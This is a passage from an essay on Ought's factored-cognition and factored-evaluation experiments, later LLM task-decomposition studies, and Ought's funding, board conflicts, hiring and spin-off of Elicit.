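The first example applies the do-nothing function to a copy of itself, and the second uses a function that takes two inputs and returns the first. After these two examples, Affable could evaluate every later expression without human help, including exponentiation and programs that loop forever. Two examples were probably enough because the language has few rules. The first involves applying a function and looking up a variable, and the second adds a case where the variable isn't the most recent one.

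The lambda calculus is a small language that can express any computation, so the test confirmed Stuhlmüller's point that such a system can run any algorithm. But Elkins had a known procedure for evaluating the language, so the test couldn't show whether people can find a decomposition for themselves.

Ought described its work with Mosaic and Relay as exploratory and meant to improve its methods and intuitions. It expected this exploratory work to continue for at least a few more months.

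### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers to asking them to compare answers, an approach it called factored evaluation. Instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant now had to decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer. Ought had found that producing answers to interesting questions took enormous trees, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Comparing answers also suits machine learning, because the comparison can serve as a reward for the system that produced them.

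In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between the answers of two experts who had read a whole music review. One expert was honest and the other was trying to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to another judge in the same position. These trees of questions also grew, and one ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 22 participants, without producing an answer. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but concluded that a few people would have to work them out deliberately.

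Ought then tried a simpler experiment, reported in Ought (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it, and wrote a short argument supported by quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the group accepted the claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, with 2,722 judgments in total.

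Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. With arguments two levels deep, the group accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but it also rejected 14 true ones. It was right on 34 of the 49 claims, or 69%, whereas rejecting everything would have scored 51%. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and under another reasonable rule the score fell to 55%. With arguments one level deep, the score was 65%. Ought couldn't show a real difference between the two depths, which is a serious gap because factored cognition depends on deeper trees doing better.

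One example of how context gets lost is a false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Remarks scattered through the review, such as one that a member of the group was a college graduate, made this clear but were hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

### Criticism and later evidence

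By 2022 some critics in the alignment field thought Relay had only confirmed what companies already knew. They argued that a business owner and a lawyer usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law, and that firms have had every incentive to fix this for centuries. Defenders replied that copies of one model would have no office politics and could all learn an elaborate way of working at once, whereas a company has to teach it to each new employee. One defender had predicted before anybody played Relay that ten minutes would be far too short for the harder puzzles, so Relay's failure hadn't changed his mind.

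An Ought employee replied that people could trade examples for and against forever, and asked how the field could get better at learning from results, for instance by stating predictions in advance. The question was good but didn't answer the objection. If most hard thinking in ordinary organisations can't easily be split up, Ought needed a specific reason to expect its own trees to do better.

Language models have since made such experiments much cheaper. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They gave every move to a separate call to a small model, which saw only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. For each move,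 they sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other.

If a single answer is right with probability p and the lead required is k, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If the model is wrong once in a thousand moves, then without voting it would almost certainly fail within the first several thousand. With k = 3 and independent errors, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the whole run has roughly a 0.1% chance of failing. The actual run had no errors. A check like this at every step might well have caught the bug that defeated 41 Relay players. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they described finding good decompositions automatically as a separate open question. The result resembles Elkins's in that respect.

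In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison close to the one Relay lacked. They had a single model follow a plan while seeing all the earlier work, then gave the same steps to separate workers that each received only a short note from the previous worker. The table shows how much using separate workers changed the score for three models, listed in order of ability.

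| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | +0.194 | +0.157 | +0.023 |
| Office tasks needing exact earlier results | −0.005 | −0.086 | −0.014 |
| Travel plans, strict overall constraints | +0.017 | +0.161 | −0.233 |

In the text game, a worker needs to know little more than where an object is, which fits in a short note. A travel plan has to satisfy constraints such as consistency across the whole trip, and the strongest of the three models did far better on it when it could see everything at once. This pattern suggests that splitting a task helps partly because it keeps weaker models from getting distracted, and that this benefit shrinks as models improve. All three models are small by 2026 standards, though, so the pattern may not extend to the best systems. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) describes a similar divide between loosely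 and tightly connected tasks, and adds that more agents or deeper recursion didn't reliably help.

Models also still have difficulty finding the decomposition. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break down estimates such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, and its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Much stronger models still seem to rely on examples. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) reports that removing worked examples of decomposition from its system's instructions reduced performance by 70% on average. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that models generally made poor use of its tools for delegating work until training taught them specific ways to divide a long document.

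## What the funding and hiring records show

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $525,000 to Ought in May 2018, before anyone had tried factored cognition with a group of people. With no results to evaluate, the funder had to judge Ought's plan and the people behind it.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* gives four reasons for the grant:

- Research on deliberation and amplification is an important and neglected approach to AI safety.
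- Christiano was excited by Ought's plan and work, and Open Philanthropy trusted his judgement.
- The plan looked flexible, and Stuhlmüller seemed ready to notice problems and adjust to them.
- Some "minor indications" suggested that Ought was well run. Noah Goodman's involvement would help to attract talent and money, the Stanford-StartX accelerator had accepted Ought, and Stuhlmüller had already done some research, built and tested prototypes, and given talks.

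Open Philanthropy's write-up gives two figures for hiring. In the summary, Open Philanthropy expected the grant and a separate gift from Christiano to pay for up to three new hires and support Ought for one to three years. Under the budget, Ought would hire up to four people by 2020, probably a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. The lower figure fits a later remark about maintaining "a four-person team", which would be Stuhlmüller and three others, but Open Philanthropy didn't explain the difference.

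Open Philanthropy expected few academic papers from Ought and would treat any as a bonus. Ought would mostly publish notes, code and progress reports online. This saved a tiny organisation a lot of work, but meant few journal or conference reviewers would check the research, so the funder and its advisers were largely responsible for judging it.

Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who investigated the grant, planned to phone Stuhlmüller once a year with a technical adviser. He would ask about progress on hiring, research, software and testing, whether other researchers were noticing the work or building on it, and whether any significant plans had changed. Open Philanthropy set no numerical targets. If the research looked impressive to Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers, Dewey expected to lean strongly towards more funding when Ought wanted to hire again or to keep its team going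 after two to two and a half years. He considered other measures of success less important.

### Christiano's four roles

Christiano was one of those technical advisers. He also donated to Ought, served on its board, and had written the research agenda that Ought took up.

Open Philanthropy disclosed most of this. It called him its technical adviser, mentioned his gift, and cited one of his posts to explain why amplification mattered, but it left out his seat on Ought's board and the size of the gift. Tax filings on ProPublica show that he joined the board before the grant, since they list him as a member in the period that ended in February 2018. Ought also disclosed the connection, describing him on an early team page as "Board member & collaborator".

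The filings also show that Ought took in $809,500 in the year to February 2019. If that includes both his gift and all of Open Philanthropy's grant, he gave at most about $284,500.

There are still good reasons to rely on him. Probably nobody understood amplification better in 2018, and a neglected field has few qualified judges. He took no pay from Ought in any year on record and had put his own money into it, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

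But Christiano's endorsement was not independent, because Ought was investigating an assumption that his own research programme needed, and he helped to oversee the organisation. Someone in that position can sincerely overrate the project. Open Philanthropy's reasons also overlap more than the list suggests, since the case for amplification's importance came largely from Christiano as well. Other people were able to assess the idea, as Yudkowsky did in his long critique. The write-up mentions no outside assessment of amplification, though Open Philanthropy may have sought some privately. Open Philanthropy did plan for "another technical advisor" to join Dewey's calls, presumably someone other than Christiano.

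His support was good evidence that Ought understood amplification and was asking a useful question about it, but much weaker evidence that amplification itself was worth funding.

In 2019 Christiano made a public case for Ought, and stated that he was a donor and board member. He argued that machine learning trains a system to do well on something measurable, so at best the system behaves like an expert with an incentive to do well on the same measure. If the people in charge can't tell good work from bad, they need some other way to draw out the expert's knowledge. Ought was studying this problem with human experts. Christiano's best guess about how to align AI could involve training AI systems to replace the people in Ought's experiments. He wanted those experiments to work well at scale before any AI system was powerful enough to take part, and he expected to learn enough along the way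 to revise the scheme substantially or reject it.

Christiano also had a reason for supporting Ought that depended less on his views about alignment. He argued that it is easier to get someone to run a conference with high approval ratings than one that helps people work out how to get what they want, because the ratings are available immediately. He was more confident that this problem was real than that researchers understood AI alignment correctly. He said Ought wouldn't be his highest priority without the connection to AI, but with it, he thought Ought was probably the best place for an extra dollar of AI safety money. This was a much stronger claim than Open Philanthropy had made, but Open Philanthropy was already relying on his judgement.

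### Smaller grants

Ought's next largest known grant of 2018 was $225,000 over two years from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The institute names Owain Evans at Oxford as the primary investigator, and Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the grant as joint with Stuhlmüller. The institute already had experience with both men, having given them $227,000 for work on inferring human values. The proposal still rested on Christiano's idea, which its abstract presents as a promising alternative to methods that may stop being safe once a system becomes more capable than its human overseer. Nobody could yet test the idea directly, so Evans and Stuhlmüller proposed to use people as stand-ins for the AI.

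The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work to improve humanity's long-run prospects, added $10,000 in November. The fund wrote in *November 2018* (2018) that it thought Ought had a strong team and an approach worth trying, but kept the grant small because Ought was finding it harder to hire people than to raise money. It made the grant partly to show what sort of organisation it was likely to fund in future. In the same round it gave $20,000 to Ozzie Gooen, a former Ought contractor, for his own forecasting community. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) lists another $50,000 for Ought the following April.

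### The first team

Much of the early team came from Stuhlmüller's research circle or the small community working on AI risk. Evans, who served on the board with Stuhlmüller and Christiano, had co-written work with Stuhlmüller and was a postdoctoral researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. The adviser was Goodman, whose lab Stuhlmüller had worked in. According to ProPublica, Stuhlmüller took no salary in the first filing period and $120,577 in the year to February 2019.

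Contractors wrote most of the software. Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built the first version of Mosaic, and Ben Weinstein-Raun built Patchwork. Later in 2018 the web developer Zak Miller, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of language, overhauled Mosaic for the group sessions, while Goldhaber ran Relay. Ought liked being able to hire people for what they did best and then let them move on, as Gooen did after designing Mosaic, but it couldn't build a stable team this way. Within a year Mosaic had passed to a new developer and Elkins had replaced Patchwork with Affable, so Ought probably lost some of what the first developers had learned.

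By July Ought had also hired Ben Rachbach as interim head of operations. He had been a software engineer and, before that, a research analyst at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew.

### Hundreds of candidates, few hires

By July 2018 Ought had considered 117 potential hires, including some it had never contacted and others still going through the process, and had filled none of its four advertised full-time roles. Ought attributed this to a high bar and to a lack of time for recruiting until shortly before. The roughly 400 hours that Stuhlmüller had spent on the slow-judgments project probably left him less time to recruit.

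Ought also first favoured engineers with experience in machine learning or web development, then realised that it needed someone with a broad background in computer science, ideally someone who knew functional programming and had built interpreters or compilers. This makes sense given that Stuhlmüller thought of a group of question-answerers as something like a programming language, but few people fit the description.

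In November, Ought hired Derek Elkins after considering about 70 candidates. Elkins had been active in the community around the functional programming language Haskell since 2001, and Edward Kmett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had referred him.

The search for a chief operating officer went worse. Ought considered about 60 people, found through personal contacts, direct applications and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It invited four for onsite interviews but hired none of them that year. It wanted one person to help lead the organisation, manage daily operations, recruit staff and understand the research at a high level. By December it was considering advertising a narrower operations job instead. Ben West ran both searches until he started a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism in November.

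Seven months after the grant, Ought had permanently filled only one of the four posts in Open Philanthropy's budget, the research engineer. A contractor was doing the web development, an interim head was running operations, and the researcher's post was empty. Hiring was slow, but the budget allowed until 2020 to fill the posts.

### Short of people, or of money?

In July 2018, Ought said it was "primarily talent-constrained" and not actively looking for donations. Its tax filings on ProPublica suggest this was true only while it struggled to hire.

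| Period ending | Income | Spending | Net assets at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $118,275 | $82,477 | $35,719 |
| February 2019 | $809,500 | $546,024 | $292,751 |
| February 2020 | $4,745,714 | $1,183,867 | $3,835,849 |

In the year to February 2019, Ought spent slightly more than the Open Philanthropy grant. Its remaining money would have lasted about six months at that rate, or three months at the next year's rate. With the team it wanted from the start, Ought would have needed more money well before the two years ended.

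The extra spending paid for a larger staff. The filing for the year to February 2020 lists pay for Stuhlmüller, Rachbach, Elkins, Jungwon Byun, the software engineer William Saunders and Evans, who was paid less and had become a research scientist at Ought in 2019. Saunders had first come to the office in September 2018 as a visiting student from the University of Toronto. Ought had therefore roughly met the grant's hiring plan by its deadline. But not everyone stayed long, and neither Elkins nor Saunders appears on a team page that Ought put up in about 2020.

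Byun, previously head of growth at the lending company Upstart, filled the chief operating officer job in 2019. The filing and the later team page both list her as "Cofounder & COO", and the later page also changes Stuhlmüller's title from president to cofounder and president. Later accounts of Ought may therefore name two founders, although Open Philanthropy named only Stuhlmüller in 2018 and the early team page didn't include Byun.

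### The renewals

In November 2019, a year and a half after its first grant, Open Philanthropy awarded Ought a second grant of $1,000,000 over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the same sum in *Ought — General Support (2019)*. A third grant followed in January 2020.

The funders' pages list different amounts for the third grant. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives $1,593,333, while Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives $1,333,333, which is $260,000 less. In its announcement of new donations that February, Ought (2020) said that $260,000 of Open Philanthropy's support came through a partnership with the organisation Effective Giving and the donor Ben Delo, so Good Ventures almost certainly recorded only its own share. The larger figure also fits Ought's total of $2,593,333 for the two renewals.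 With the 2018 grant, Open Philanthropy's support came to $3,118,333.

Open Philanthropy had said in 2018 that it would look for impressive research, but it never published an assessment of the experiments, even when it announced the two renewals. In 2020 it wrote only that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

Christiano's personal funding of Ought had meanwhile grown. He gave $900,000, nearly a quarter of the $3.8 million that Ought announced, and he was still on the board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $150,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $100,000.

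### Elicit leaves Ought

The work that grew out of this money ended up mainly in Elicit, a company that Ought spun off in September 2023 to run its research assistant of the same name, which is built on language models. Elicit is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. Ought sold it intellectual property and transferred most of its staff there in return for shares (Ought, 2023). The new company had raised $9 million.

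Stuhlmüller took no part in the board's decision to sell because he was moving to the company. Evans, Christiano and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision, with help from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Ought stated that none of the three had a conflict of interest in the new company. Open Philanthropy's 2018 write-up had included no comparable statement about Christiano. Evans succeeded Stuhlmüller as Ought's chief executive in August 2023.

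The spin-off supports Open Philanthropy's belief that Stuhlmüller would change his plans when he needed to. Open Philanthropy had also expected Ought to become more application-driven over time. The spin-off provides much less evidence about amplification, since a literature-search tool can succeed commercially whether or not people can split all hard thinking into smaller parts.

Elicit reported more than 200,000 monthly users at the spin-off and more than 400,000 in February 2025, when it raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. By October 2026 the company claimed over 5 million researchers on its home page, apparently counting everyone who had ever used Elicit, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Elicit's *Our team* still listed Stuhlmüller as cofounder and chief executive in March 2026. The company now sells a research agent that gathers evidence and writes reports with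 citations. On 30 September 2026 it added a feature that lets the agent repeat a piece of research every day or week and update the user's summary (Annamalai, 2026, *Introducing Routines*).

Ought has done little in public since the sale. In 2023 its board expected minimal operations for the next few years and said Ought might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors. Ought's net assets were just under $2 million in February 2024. In October 2026 Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, still listed Ought as a tax-exempt organisation. The listing included data from Ought's 2025 tax return and a mission statement that described it as "currently building Elicit".
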